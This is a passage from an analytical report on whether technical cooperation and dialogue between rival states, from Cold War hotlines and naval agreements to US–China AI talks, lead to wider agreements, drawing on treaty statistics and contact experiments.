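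By 2026, rivalry between the United States and China had derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. On 28 and 29 July, NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial dialogue at the Center of Excellence, one of several since 2018. Thorpe reports that the participants wanted humans to stay involved wherever nuclear facilities use AI, and opposed military strikes on nuclear facilities. The centre has therefore outlasted the political conditions that made it possible, and experts still use it. But these experts cannot commit their governments, and more than forty years of contact on nuclear security have not led to a treaty between the two countries limiting their nuclear weapons.

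### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. The United States proposed a direct link in December 1962. The two governments signed an agreement to set it up on 20 June 1963, and the teletype link went into service on 30 August. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step and hoped that "more encompassing measures will follow".

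The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed the hotline agreement within weeks, but the missile crisis had pushed the two governments towards both. The dates also weaken the idea that Kennedy's speech of 10 June set off that summer's concessions, since the Soviet Union had already accepted the American proposal for a hotline on 5 April (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*).

Leaders have used the hotline in several crises, with mixed results. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson and Premier Kosygin exchanged twenty messages. After Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin that he was sending forces to the scene only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Kosygin also rejected Egyptian claims that America had joined the war, partly because Johnson had personally assured him that it had not, and partly because his own intelligence services had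 seen nothing unusual. On 10 June Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

Simon and Simon (2020) argue in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* that the hotline helped leaders trust each other during crises, as well as carrying messages quickly. By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic channels were at least as fast. But in their view, using the private line signalled that each leader would act for the moment as if he trusted the other, which let them believe messages they might otherwise have dismissed. This trust lasted only as long as the crisis and could collapse sooner if events contradicted a leader's assurances.

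During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev already trusted each other, and sent only eight of their 30 messages that October by the US–Soviet hotline. They exchanged five on 23 October, when Israel was ignoring a ceasefire. The next day the Soviet Union threatened to intervene alone, and the United States put its forces worldwide on higher alert. Simon and Simon chose two crises that the superpowers managed successfully, so their study cannot establish that the hotline made success more likely. In other crises, leaders used it mainly to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger recalled sending a hotline message for that purpose during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, and President Carter said he used the line to send his toughest message as president after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

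The hotline has nevertheless outlasted every downturn in relations, and the two governments have improved it several times. In 1971 they added satellite links and signed a companion agreement on nuclear accidents, which set out when each would notify the other of events such as missile launches. The companion agreement is adjacent spillover, although it also depended on the wider arms talks of the time, whose delegations negotiated it. Thomas Schelling, an economist and early advocate of the hotline, had hoped for much more. In 1984 he wrote that the hotline had not been the last step but "certainly did not initiate a proliferation of preparatory measures" for calming crises.

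### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. Captains cut across each other's bows and pilots flew mock attacks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. Leaders of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. Naval officers from both countries were to meet every year to review complaints.

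The first serious test of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement came in October 1973, when the superpowers had about 150 ships in the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war. The rules did not stop Soviet ships from practising attacks on American aircraft carriers, but the two fleets avoided a clash. The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the Korean airliner. The 1985 meeting was months late because a Soviet sentry had killed an American officer in East Germany.

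The agreement lasted because both navies wanted to sail close to each other without losing ships or starting a war by accident. Captains could see for themselves whether the other side was following the rules, so nobody had to inspect anything secret. The negotiators also left out the most contentious subjects, such as submerged submarines and a fixed minimum distance between ships.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union led to more than the hotline did. A 1973 protocol extended protection to civilian ships. Britain signed a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and other NATO members followed. In 1989 the American and Soviet governments applied the same approach to their armies and air forces in an agreement on dangerous military activities. These are good examples of adjacent spillover, since they reused the original rules and procedures.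 But when Gorbachev's government pressed for limits on the navies themselves, the American government refused.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In the mid-1980s the negotiation expert William Ury and others proposed a crisis centre that Americans and Soviets would run together. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to a less ambitious plan, in which each would set up its own Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with staff on duty at all hours to exchange messages in an agreed format.

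That December, the two leaders signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, which gave the centres much of their early work. Later agreements added more, until the centres transmitted most of the notifications that arms control required. The centres made those agreements easier to carry out, but there is little sign that either government signed a treaty because they existed.

The record of the US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres since 2022 shows that a channel depends heavily on the agreements it serves. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the notifications required by its last nuclear treaty with the United States, and Washington then stopped sending its own. Both countries kept announcing launches of long-range missiles under a separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024, Russia warned Washington through the centres about half an hour before it fired a new type of missile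 at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The warning reduced the risk that the Americans would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack, but it did not prevent the strike.

Several writers have proposed the centres as a model for the planned AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, Al-Sayed (2026) sees a benefit in the fixed format, because governments would have to work out in advance what they need to report. The main difference is that a government knows when it is about to launch a missile, whereas a private company is likely to learn of an AI incident first, so a government that does not require companies to report incidents may have nothing to send.

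### American and Chinese ships and aircraft

The equivalent arrangements between the United States and China are weaker. An American official suggested a hotline to Beijing in 1971, believing that China could easily accept one, but the two governments did not agree on it until 1998. In January 1998 they also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for regular meetings on safety at sea but contained no rules for captains or pilots.

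On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. For hours, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls. The governments ended the crisis through ordinary diplomacy, and the maritime group did not discuss the collision until that September.

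In 2014 the two defence ministries adopted rules for encounters at sea, and a year later they added rules for encounters in the air. Cooperation may have deepened here, but only after 16 years of meetings and a fatal collision. The rules have had limited effect. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

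The meetings have also been easy to interrupt. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, when they were most needed to prevent accidents. They resumed in April 2024, after Xi and Biden agreed to restore military contacts. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting through worse disputes, but both wanted to keep operating close to each other. China wants the United States to stop its patrols near the Chinese coast. From Beijing's point of view, rules that made those patrols safer would also make them easier to continue.

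## Statistical studies of agreements between states

Unlike the case histories, large samples of treaties include uneventful cases, so researchers can compare states that had cooperated with states that had not. They have found that states with existing agreements tend to sign more. But the best evidence concerns agreements with third countries, and rivals make up a tiny share of the data.

### Partners in common

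In *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, Kinne (2013) examined whether two states were more likely to sign an agreement if both already had one with the same third state. Kinne analysed 1,709 agreements that pairs of states made between the Second World War and 1980, covering trade in commodities, military matters other than alliances, science, and fisheries.

When a state sees its partner risk making an agreement with another country, it learns something about that country's reliability and the terms it will accept. The Soviet Union signed exchange agreements with Belgium, Norway, France and Britain before it signed a similar one, the Lacy–Zarubin agreement, with the United States, so the US government could see what its allies had obtained.

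An agreement can also harm a state outside it, which then needs an agreement of its own. In 2000 a fisheries agreement limited China to 600 boats in Japanese waters, though China had asked for 4,000. Chinese crews moved into South Korean waters, and a year later an agreement between South Korea and China came into force. The two governments needed a shared problem to reach it, but not much trust.

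Kinne's model treats treaties as a network that grows one link at a time. In a computer simulation, each state proposes an agreement to the partner it values most, and the other state accepts if it would gain too. How much a state values a partner depends on weights for trade, distance, wealth, military power and the number of partners the two states share. The program adjusts the weights until the simulated networks resemble the real one. The weight on shared partners measures how much they affect a state's choice of partner, after accounting for the other factors in the model.

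The weight on shared partners was 0.5493. The model works in logarithms, so one more shared partner raises the chance of an agreement by 73% (*e*^0.5493 ≈ 1.73), and five more multiply it by more than 15. For science agreements alone, one more shared partner raised the chance by 121%. These increases are proportionally large, but the starting chance is small. If two states had a 1% chance of signing, one more shared partner would raise it to about 1.7%.

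If this holds for AI, Chinese agreements with American allies could make it easier for China and the United States to reach one. But Kinne did not test the spillover hypothesis, which is that two states' first agreement with each other leads to their next.

### Influence or likeness

States that share partners also tend to be alike. France and West Germany might each sign a science agreement with Italy, and then one with each other, because all three are neighbours with good universities. In that case, the agreements with Italy would not have caused the one between France and West Germany.

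The simplest remedy is to add measures of similarity between states to the model, as Kinne did. When the model also included shared partners, the estimated effects of wealth, power and membership of the same international organisations shrank, so similarity and shared partners overlap a good deal as explanations. Another limitation is that a model can adjust only for factors that someone has measured.

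Kinne (2018), in *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network*, applied stronger methods to defense cooperation agreements from 1980 to 2010. These agreements cover matters such as joint exercises, arms purchases and classified information, but do not oblige either side to defend the other. The main model compares each pair of states with itself over time, which rules out constant traits of the pair, such as geography or a colonial past, as explanations for the result.

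Kinne added a check somewhat like a placebo test. If shared partners help by providing information, they should matter before two states sign their first agreement, and much less once the two know each other directly. If something else makes a state attractive, such as a growing arms industry, that feature should keep attracting the same partner after the first agreement.

The results fit the information explanation. The predicted chance of a first agreement rose from about 25% to nearly 75% as the number of shared partners increased from its minimum to its median. Shared partners had no clear effect on later agreements. But this method drops every pair that never signed, because their outcome never changed, so it can't show whether unwilling states will ever sign, only when willing ones do. In a simpler model that kept all pairs, the chance of two typical states signing in any one year stayed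 well below 1%, however many partners they shared.

A political thaw could still produce much of this pattern. Comparing a pair of states with itself does not remove the effect of a thaw, because a thaw happens over time. When Moscow became more open to the West in the 1950s, it signed agreements with several Western European countries and then with the United States, and its new policy could explain all of them. Kinne could reply that a thaw should encourage later agreements as much as first ones. But states that already have a defence agreement are usually on good terms, so a thaw changes less for them. The check makes a thaw a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

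Several findings of the 2018 study are discouraging for the United States and China. Pairs of powerful states were less likely than others to sign a first defence agreement, although more likely to sign further ones. Shared partners mattered less for states that had embassies in each other's capitals or belonged to many of the same organisations, as these two do. In the 1980s, when the world was last divided between rival superpowers, shared partners had almost no effect on defence agreements, and military power and trade mattered most. However, the 2013 study found strong effects earlier in the Cold War, including on military agreements, so superpower rivalry does not always prevent such effects.

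### From one subject to another

Investment treaties and defence agreements from 1990 to 2010 give mixed evidence on whether cooperation in one area spreads to others. An investment treaty made a pair of states about 95% more likely to sign a defence agreement, but a defence agreement made them about 21% less likely to sign an investment treaty.

One possible reason is that governments want different things from the two kinds of agreement. Rich countries often use investment treaties to protect their companies in weaker countries, which have little say over the terms. Defence agreements treat the partners more equally and strengthen both, which may make a partner harder to bargain with. Whatever the reason, cooperation on one subject can reduce the chance of cooperation on another, even between friendly states.

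### International organisations and conflict

Other researchers have studied whether belonging to the same international organisations makes states less likely to fight. In 1998 Bruce Russett, John Oneal and David Davis reported that between 1950 and 1985, pairs of states with more shared memberships had fewer militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force. They counted every shared membership equally, whether in a fisheries commission or a military alliance.

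Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?*, classified organisations by their structure, their purpose and how closely their members' interests aligned. They argued that an organisation reduces conflict only if it can change how states bargain, such as by uncovering private information or imposing a penalty. Most shared memberships made little difference in their data. The organisations most likely to reduce disputes had a security mandate, well-developed institutions and members who broadly agreed with each other.

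In *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, Pevehouse and Russett (2006) used data from 1885 to 2000 and found that intergovernmental organisations made up mostly of democracies reduced the risk of disputes between members. They argued that democracies can make more believable promises, are more used to settling disputes by law, and can pass these habits on to other members.

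These findings differ partly because the researchers classified the same organisations differently. Neither finding offers much hope for a new US–China technical body, which would have few powers, only one democracy among its two members, and disagreement between them about security. States on good terms also join more organisations together, so in all such studies peace may be causing some of the shared memberships. Even if membership prevents fighting, two states can avoid war for decades without agreeing on rules for a new technology.

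### When technical help spreads weapons

The best statistical evidence that technical cooperation can do harm comes from civilian nuclear aid. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries receiving such aid were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of aid that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. The danger was greatest when the recipient also faced a military threat. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

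*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found a similar pattern in technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also inspects nuclear facilities. Countries that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle (producing and handling reactor fuel) were more likely to have a weapons programme. The agency offers this aid partly to reward countries for forgoing nuclear weapons, so the cooperation may have undermined the agreement it was supposed to support.

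In *Correspondence* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article. In separate research, Matthew Kroenig had found that the danger came mainly from "sensitive" help, such as weapon designs or plants for enriching uranium, rather than from ordinary civilian aid. The political scientist Nicholas Miller went further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that an energy programme gives a country more technical ability, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because it depends on foreign fuel and parts.

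A further problem is that suppliers choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers favoured their allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with a dangerous enemy has its own reason to want a bomb, so it might have started a weapons programme without any aid. A government that already wants a bomb also has a reason to ask for a reactor. Statistical controls can account for military threats better than for secret intentions, which do not appear in the data. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so a few doubtful cases can change any estimate of how much aid increases the risk.

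The evidence is still good enough to take leaks seriously, especially when the help is close to what a weapons programme needs. In AI, sharing a method for testing whether a model can design a cyberattack comes closer to this than sharing a list of definitions. But the countries that received nuclear help were mostly friends of the supplier. Governments have been more careful about what they give rivals, as the American decisions about locks for nuclear weapons showed, so leaks between rivals might be smaller.

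### Scientific co-authorship

Much of the recent work on the United States and China measures how political relations affect research, rather than whether research improves political relations. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared scientists' careers and citations before and after tensions rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD programme. Scientists in China also began to cite American research much less, although Americans did not cite Chinese research less.

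As in the Cold War exchanges, political relations seem to have changed before joint research did. Testing whether joint research improves relations would require a case where it increased for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a new telescope that both countries had to use. Even then, any effect of additional joint papers would be hard to detect, because relations also depend on wars, elections and trade disputes.

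### Too few rivals

Treaty collections leave out negotiations that failed, and governments mostly sign agreements to do what they are already willing to do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein examined governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad. Earlier research had found that these governments avoided such restrictions more often than governments that had made no promise. Von Stein found that much of the difference had existed before they signed. Rivals that agree to a technical project may likewise have been closer to a wider agreement from the start.

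Pairs of rivals are also rare. A world of 190 states has 17,955 possible pairs, and if 50 of these are serious rivals, they make up less than 0.3% of the total. If technical cooperation raised the chance of a wider agreement by ten percentage points for ordinary pairs and lowered it by ten points for rivals, the average effect would be an increase of about 9.9 points. A researcher who reported only that average would miss the decrease among rivals.

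Adding rivalry to the model as a control, as Kinne did, does not solve this. Kinne found that it hardly changed the effect of shared partners, but the control only lets rivals start from a lower chance of agreement. It does not test whether a shared partner helps rivals as much as it helps other states.

Kinne applied the 2013 model to the United States and the communist countries of Eastern Europe. Based on the treaties in place in 1980, the model gave each Eastern European country at least a 70% chance of an agreement with the United States in the following years. Kinne sees the improvement in relations over the 1980s as support for this forecast, but lacked the data to check it properly. The forecast also fits the start of the decade poorly, since US–Soviet scientific cooperation shrank after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A count of past treaties could not have predicted that decline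 or Gorbachev's rise to power.

A study restricted to rivals would have too few cases. If joint technical projects doubled the rate of later agreements from 10% to 20%, a researcher would need about 200 rival pairs with a project and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The political scientist William Thompson counted only about 170 strategic rivalries between 1816 and 1999, few of them between major powers. Counting each year of a rivalry separately would produce thousands of observations, but observations of the same two countries in consecutive years, such as the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 and 1984, are not independent.

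## Experiments on contact between hostile groups

Researchers can't randomly assign states to cooperate with a rival, but they have randomly assigned people to work with members of a hostile group. Afterwards, these people usually treat the individuals they met somewhat better. The effect on how they treat the rest of the group is smaller and less certain, but it matters most for whether technical cooperation leads to wider agreements.

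### Allport's conditions

The psychologist Gordon Allport set out the contact hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), drawing on studies of desegregated American workplaces and housing. He argued that contact reduces prejudice when the two groups have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. Without such conditions, he warned, "the more contact the more trouble".

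American and Chinese engineers running a joint AI test could meet the first three conditions fairly easily. The fourth is harder, because both governments would have to keep supporting the contact when relations were bad.

### Sherif's summer camp

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma. For about a week, the boys lived in two groups that did not meet. Sherif's staff then set the groups against each other in a tournament, and the boys burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not reduce the hostility, and some of the meals became food fights.

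The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The water supply failed, a film cost more than either group could pay, and a truck had to be pulled with a rope. The boys soon went back to insulting each other after the first task, but the hostility faded over several days. The share of friendship choices that went to the opposing group rose from 6% to 36% in one group and from 8% to 23% in the other.

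There are good reasons to doubt that the Oklahoma experiment proves a shared problem can reconcile enemies, although many people have taken it that way. *The Lost Boys* (2018), by the psychologist Gina Perry, describes a camp that Sherif had run in New York State the year before the Oklahoma experiment and abandoned. Those boys had made friends before the staff divided them. When the staff damaged tents and took belongings to start a fight, the boys worked out that the adults were responsible and did not turn on each other. In Oklahoma, Sherif kept the groups apart from the start.

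Sherif also had no comparison camp where boys spent more time together without the shared tasks, so the hostility might have faded anyway. The hostility was only about two weeks old, and the boys came from similar white, Protestant, middle-class families. No one at home was telling them the other group was a threat.

### Larger reviews and smaller effects

Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, combined 713 samples from 515 studies. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.21, so differences in contact accounted for about 4% of the differences in prejudice. They also found that the benefits usually extended beyond the people met to their whole group, and that contact helped even without Allport's conditions.

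But only about 5% of these studies assigned contact at random. In the others, people who were already less prejudiced may have sought out more contact, just as friendly states may sign more treaties. In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) therefore included only experiments that randomised contact and measured its effects at least a day after it began. Of the 27 they found, 24 showed a benefit.

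The average benefit was large, but the bigger experiments tended to find smaller effects. This can happen when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished. In the three experiments with analysis plans published in advance, the average effect was close to zero. None of the 27 experiments tested the effect of contact on racial or ethnic prejudice among people over 25, and most diplomats and senior scientists are older than that.

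Two later reviews had more evidence. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) covers only pre-registered experiments, in which researchers state in advance what they will measure. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) also includes unregistered experiments but excludes online contact. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ from each other.

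| Review | Evidence | Average effect | Pre-registered experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly not randomised | 0.43 | None available |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomised experiments | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Lowe | 41 randomised experiments | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 when combined with other help such as training | The same |
| Clochard | 61 randomised experiments | 0.29 | 0.15 |

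The effect Lowe estimates for contact alone is like raising the share of people who behave tolerantly from 50% to 54%. The typical experiment in that review involved only an hour of contact, so engineers who worked together for months might change more. But the three experiments whose average effect was close to zero included one in which Norwegian recruits lived with immigrants for eight weeks and another that lasted 16 weeks.

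In a 16-week experiment, young Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria took computer lessons in either mixed or single-religion classes. Prejudice did not change. Men in the mixed classes discriminated less than men in the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had made discrimination worse. Mixed classes may therefore have prevented harm without reducing existing hostility.

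The reviews differ on whether contact changes attitudes to the whole group. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments and found clearly weaker effects on attitudes to the whole group than to the people met. Clochard found that contact improved both, which is compatible with Lowe's result because the effect on the whole group can be real but smaller.

Allport's conditions have also turned out to be less useful than they seemed. Lowe found that experiments meeting all four were no more effective, and Clochard found smaller effects where groups shared a goal more fully. These comparisons are weak because the experiments differ in many other ways. A better method is to vary a condition within one experiment, as *Types of Contact* (Lowe, 2021) did with men of different castes in Indian cricket leagues. Having teammates from other castes led to more friendships across castes, while playing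 against men from other castes generally reduced contact between castes. American and Chinese AI specialists would be in both positions, cooperating on a test while their countries competed over the technology being tested.

### Football in Iraq

The most relevant experiment involved Christians in Iraq who had recent and serious reasons to distrust Muslims. In 2014 the Islamic State, a Sunni Muslim armed group, drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes in the north of the country. Many of them believed their Muslim neighbours had helped. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), the political scientist Salma Mousa tested whether playing football together could repair some of the damage to relations between the two groups.

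Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian teams in two cities for four leagues, each lasting two months, and added three players to every team. To make the two sets of teams comparable, Mousa first paired teams whose members felt they had similar amounts in common with Sunni Arabs. In each pair, one team chosen at random received Muslim players, who had also been displaced by the Islamic State, and the other received more Christians of similar skill. Depending on the outcome measured, the analysis covers between 183 and 459 Christian players.

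The results compare Christians on mixed teams with Christians on all-Christian teams.

| Behaviour | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Willing to join a mixed team next season | 13 percentage points higher |
| Voted to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim from another team | 26 points higher |
| Trained with Muslims six months later | 49 points higher |
| Went to a dinner with Muslim players and their families | No detectable change |
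| Used an $8 voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable change |
| Gave a $1 payment to a charity for both faiths instead of a Christian one | No detectable change |

Teammates staying together explains only part of the large effect on training, since 15% of the mixed teams recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood. Tolerance therefore extended to other Muslim footballers, but not detectably to Muslims outside the sport. Players on mixed teams were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslim civilians just as much for Christian suffering. They did agree more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, which is a more abstract belief.

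The same difference between deepening and broad spillover appears here among individuals. Joining another mixed team continues the same activity, while eating in Mosul requires trust in people who had no part in it. The comparison is imperfect because driving 40 minutes to Mosul takes more time and nerve than voting for a footballer, so contact might have improved feelings towards strangers, but not enough to justify the trip. Answering a survey required no such effort, though, and answers about neighbours and blame did not improve either.

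A small study can easily give a more hopeful answer. Mousa's earlier draft, *Overcoming the Trust Deficit* (2018), reported on a 14-team league from 2017. Christians on its mixed teams were 26 points more likely to attend a social event open to Muslims, but this effect did not appear in the 2020 results. The 2020 paper found that players on successful mixed teams were more tolerant of Muslim strangers. That may mean joint projects have to succeed before trust spreads, but at most eight teams reached a final, and Mousa had not planned this comparison in advance.

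### Peace workshops

Contact can produce lasting changes in individuals even during a civil conflict. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) studied a four-day workshop in Sri Lanka, where the government and Tamil separatists had fought since 1983. A year later, participants showed more empathy for the other ethnic group than two comparison groups did. They also donated more to help poor children from that group, which is better evidence than a survey answer because donating cost them money.

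Full-scale war returned in 2006 and ended in 2009 with a government victory. A short workshop could not reasonably be expected to prevent that. The study came out before the fighting resumed, so it cannot show whether the participants' empathy lasted through the war.

A similar survey by ALLMEP (2023), a network of Israeli and Palestinian peace groups, found that former participants in this kind of programme reported more empathy and less anger and hatred towards the other side than their peers did. The researchers had not surveyed them before they joined, so they may already have been more sympathetic.

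### Evaluations of Track II talks

The participants in these experiments were mostly private citizens, such as students and footballers. Track II talks bring together experts who might influence governments, but very few studies of these talks have used a comparison group. In *Tracking for peace*, a study of Israeli participants' experiences of talks with Palestinians, de Vries and Maoz note that researchers have rarely examined what such talks achieve politically.

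*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) reviews the evidence on dialogue in long-running conflicts. Participants usually gain empathy and trust, but in some studies they lost these gains after going home, especially if the conflict continued. Researchers have run few randomised trials. Evidence that dialogue influences policy comes mostly from single cases, in which talks gave negotiators ideas, maps or experienced people.

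Cuhadar's comparison of four sets of Israeli–Palestinian talks is the closest thing to a controlled study in the review, because the conflict and the style of meeting were roughly the same in all four. It can help explain why some talks influenced negotiations more than others, but it cannot show what would have happened without talks, since it includes no case without them.

Organisers could learn more inexpensively by finding 40 suitable experts for 20 places, choosing among them by lot, and later comparing the advice that those chosen and those not chosen gave their governments. This would show whether the meetings changed the experts' advice, but not whether anyone followed it.

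### From people to governments

Even a large effect on participants might not influence their governments. In Mousa's leagues, Muslim teammates were assigned at random, whereas governments and organisers of private talks choose who attends. If they invite people who already favour cooperation, contact can do little to change their views. If a security ministry picks people for their loyalty, contact may change them less than it changed the footballers.

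Delegates also report to superiors who were not at the meeting. A footballer can decide whom to train with, but an official who comes home trusting a Chinese or American counterpart has to persuade colleagues who may think that trust naive. Officials also change jobs, and their successors don't know their counterparts on the other side. If a third of the officials move each year, only about one in five of the original group remains after four years.

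Delegates may also learn little about the other state by coming to trust people from it. An American engineer might learn that a Chinese colleague reports test results honestly, but the colleague does not decide whether the Chinese government keeps a treaty. In models of trust between states, trust depends on the government's intentions. An engineer who trusts the colleague but doubts the government may be right about both, so when trust does not spread, the reason is not always a prejudice that more contact would remove.

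The main reply to these findings is that average attitudes are the wrong thing to measure. A leader may listen to only two or three advisers on a technical subject, and changing one adviser's mind could matter more than changing the minds of a thousand ordinary people. The Soviet scientists at Pugwash may be one example of such advisers.

The Oslo talks began in January 1993, when two Israeli academics met officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in Norway, with the knowledge of Israel's deputy foreign minister. Israeli officials later took over, and in September the two sides signed an agreement on limited Palestinian self-government. The academics had not needed to change public opinion first, but Israel had a new government that wanted progress, and the PLO was isolated and short of money after the 1991 Gulf War. This fits a study of Southeast Asian dialogues, cited by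 Fisher and colleagues, which found that ideas from unofficial talks are most likely to influence policy when decision-makers are already looking for new ones.

If a few advisers matter so much, organisers cannot rely on the average effect of contact. Suppose a series of meetings has Lowe's average effect and changes the minds of 4% of participants. In a delegation of 20, that is fewer than one person on average. If only two of the 20 can speak to the leader, the chance of changing at least one of those two minds is about 8%. Organisers can improve the odds by inviting more people with access, but the political scientist Herman Kraft has pointed out that participants close to power, though better informed and more influential, are less free to criticise official policy. Access on both sides also matters. Cuhadar found that ideas from the talks had less effect on negotiations when they reached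 only one side's decision-makers, however close the participants were to power.

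## US–China AI talks from 2019 to December 2026

American and Chinese experts had been meeting privately about the dangers of AI for four years before their governments agreed to hold talks on the subject. The governments have since met in 2024 and 2026, made a statement about nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up an incident channel. They have not announced a joint test or any other technical project. The talks are therefore evidence about whether dialogue leads to agreement, but they can't yet show whether joint technical work would.

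### Private talks and the Bletchley summit

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing started a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Its leading members, who knew how to reach their governments, included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of Brookings and a former commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. In essays they published together in 2020, Fu and Allen discussed restrictions on military AI, such as declaring some targets off limits and keeping AI-enabled weapons under human supervision. In 2024 the group published a shared glossary of AI terms.

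The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Computer scientists, including Canada's Yoshua Bengio and China's Andrew Yao, lead the talks, which focus mainly on the risk of advanced AI escaping human control. The group met in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025.

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China over objections from some members of his party, and both China and the United States backed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release. Sunak had announced the summit in June, before the scientists met at Ditchley, so their meeting cannot have caused it, though it may have affected what some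 participants said there.

Two weeks after Bletchley, President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI. They also restored military contacts and resumed work against drug trafficking. The AI talks were part of a general improvement in relations, as the better-politics account would predict.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first government talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two delegations were badly matched, according to Geopolitechs. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with the ministries that usually negotiate on AI in supporting roles. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and sent officials who specialised in AI safety and sensitive technologies. The Chinese diplomats could not settle technical questions by themselves. The Americans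 had come to talk about risk and had little to offer on the export controls that most annoyed Chinese officials.

Both governments called the meeting constructive, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. The American side complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, especially on chips. They also disagreed about who should make the rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, while the United States avoided endorsing that and spoke instead of building consensus.

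In 2024, the United States and China found it easiest to agree at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. Both resolutions were non-binding. The first came before the Geneva talks, so those talks cannot explain it.

In July China suspended nuclear arms control consultations with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. In August the two governments agreed to hold a second round of AI talks, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

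### The statement on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's official summary of the meeting includes the same point. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not make such decisions by itself.

There is a reasonable case that expert groundwork contributed to the statement. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had spent five years discussing human control of military AI and had well-connected members on both sides. Such members seem to have helped some Israeli–Palestinian talks influence negotiators. The statement also fits the group's agenda better than that of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose red lines on deceptive and self-replicating systems have not become an agreement between the two governments.

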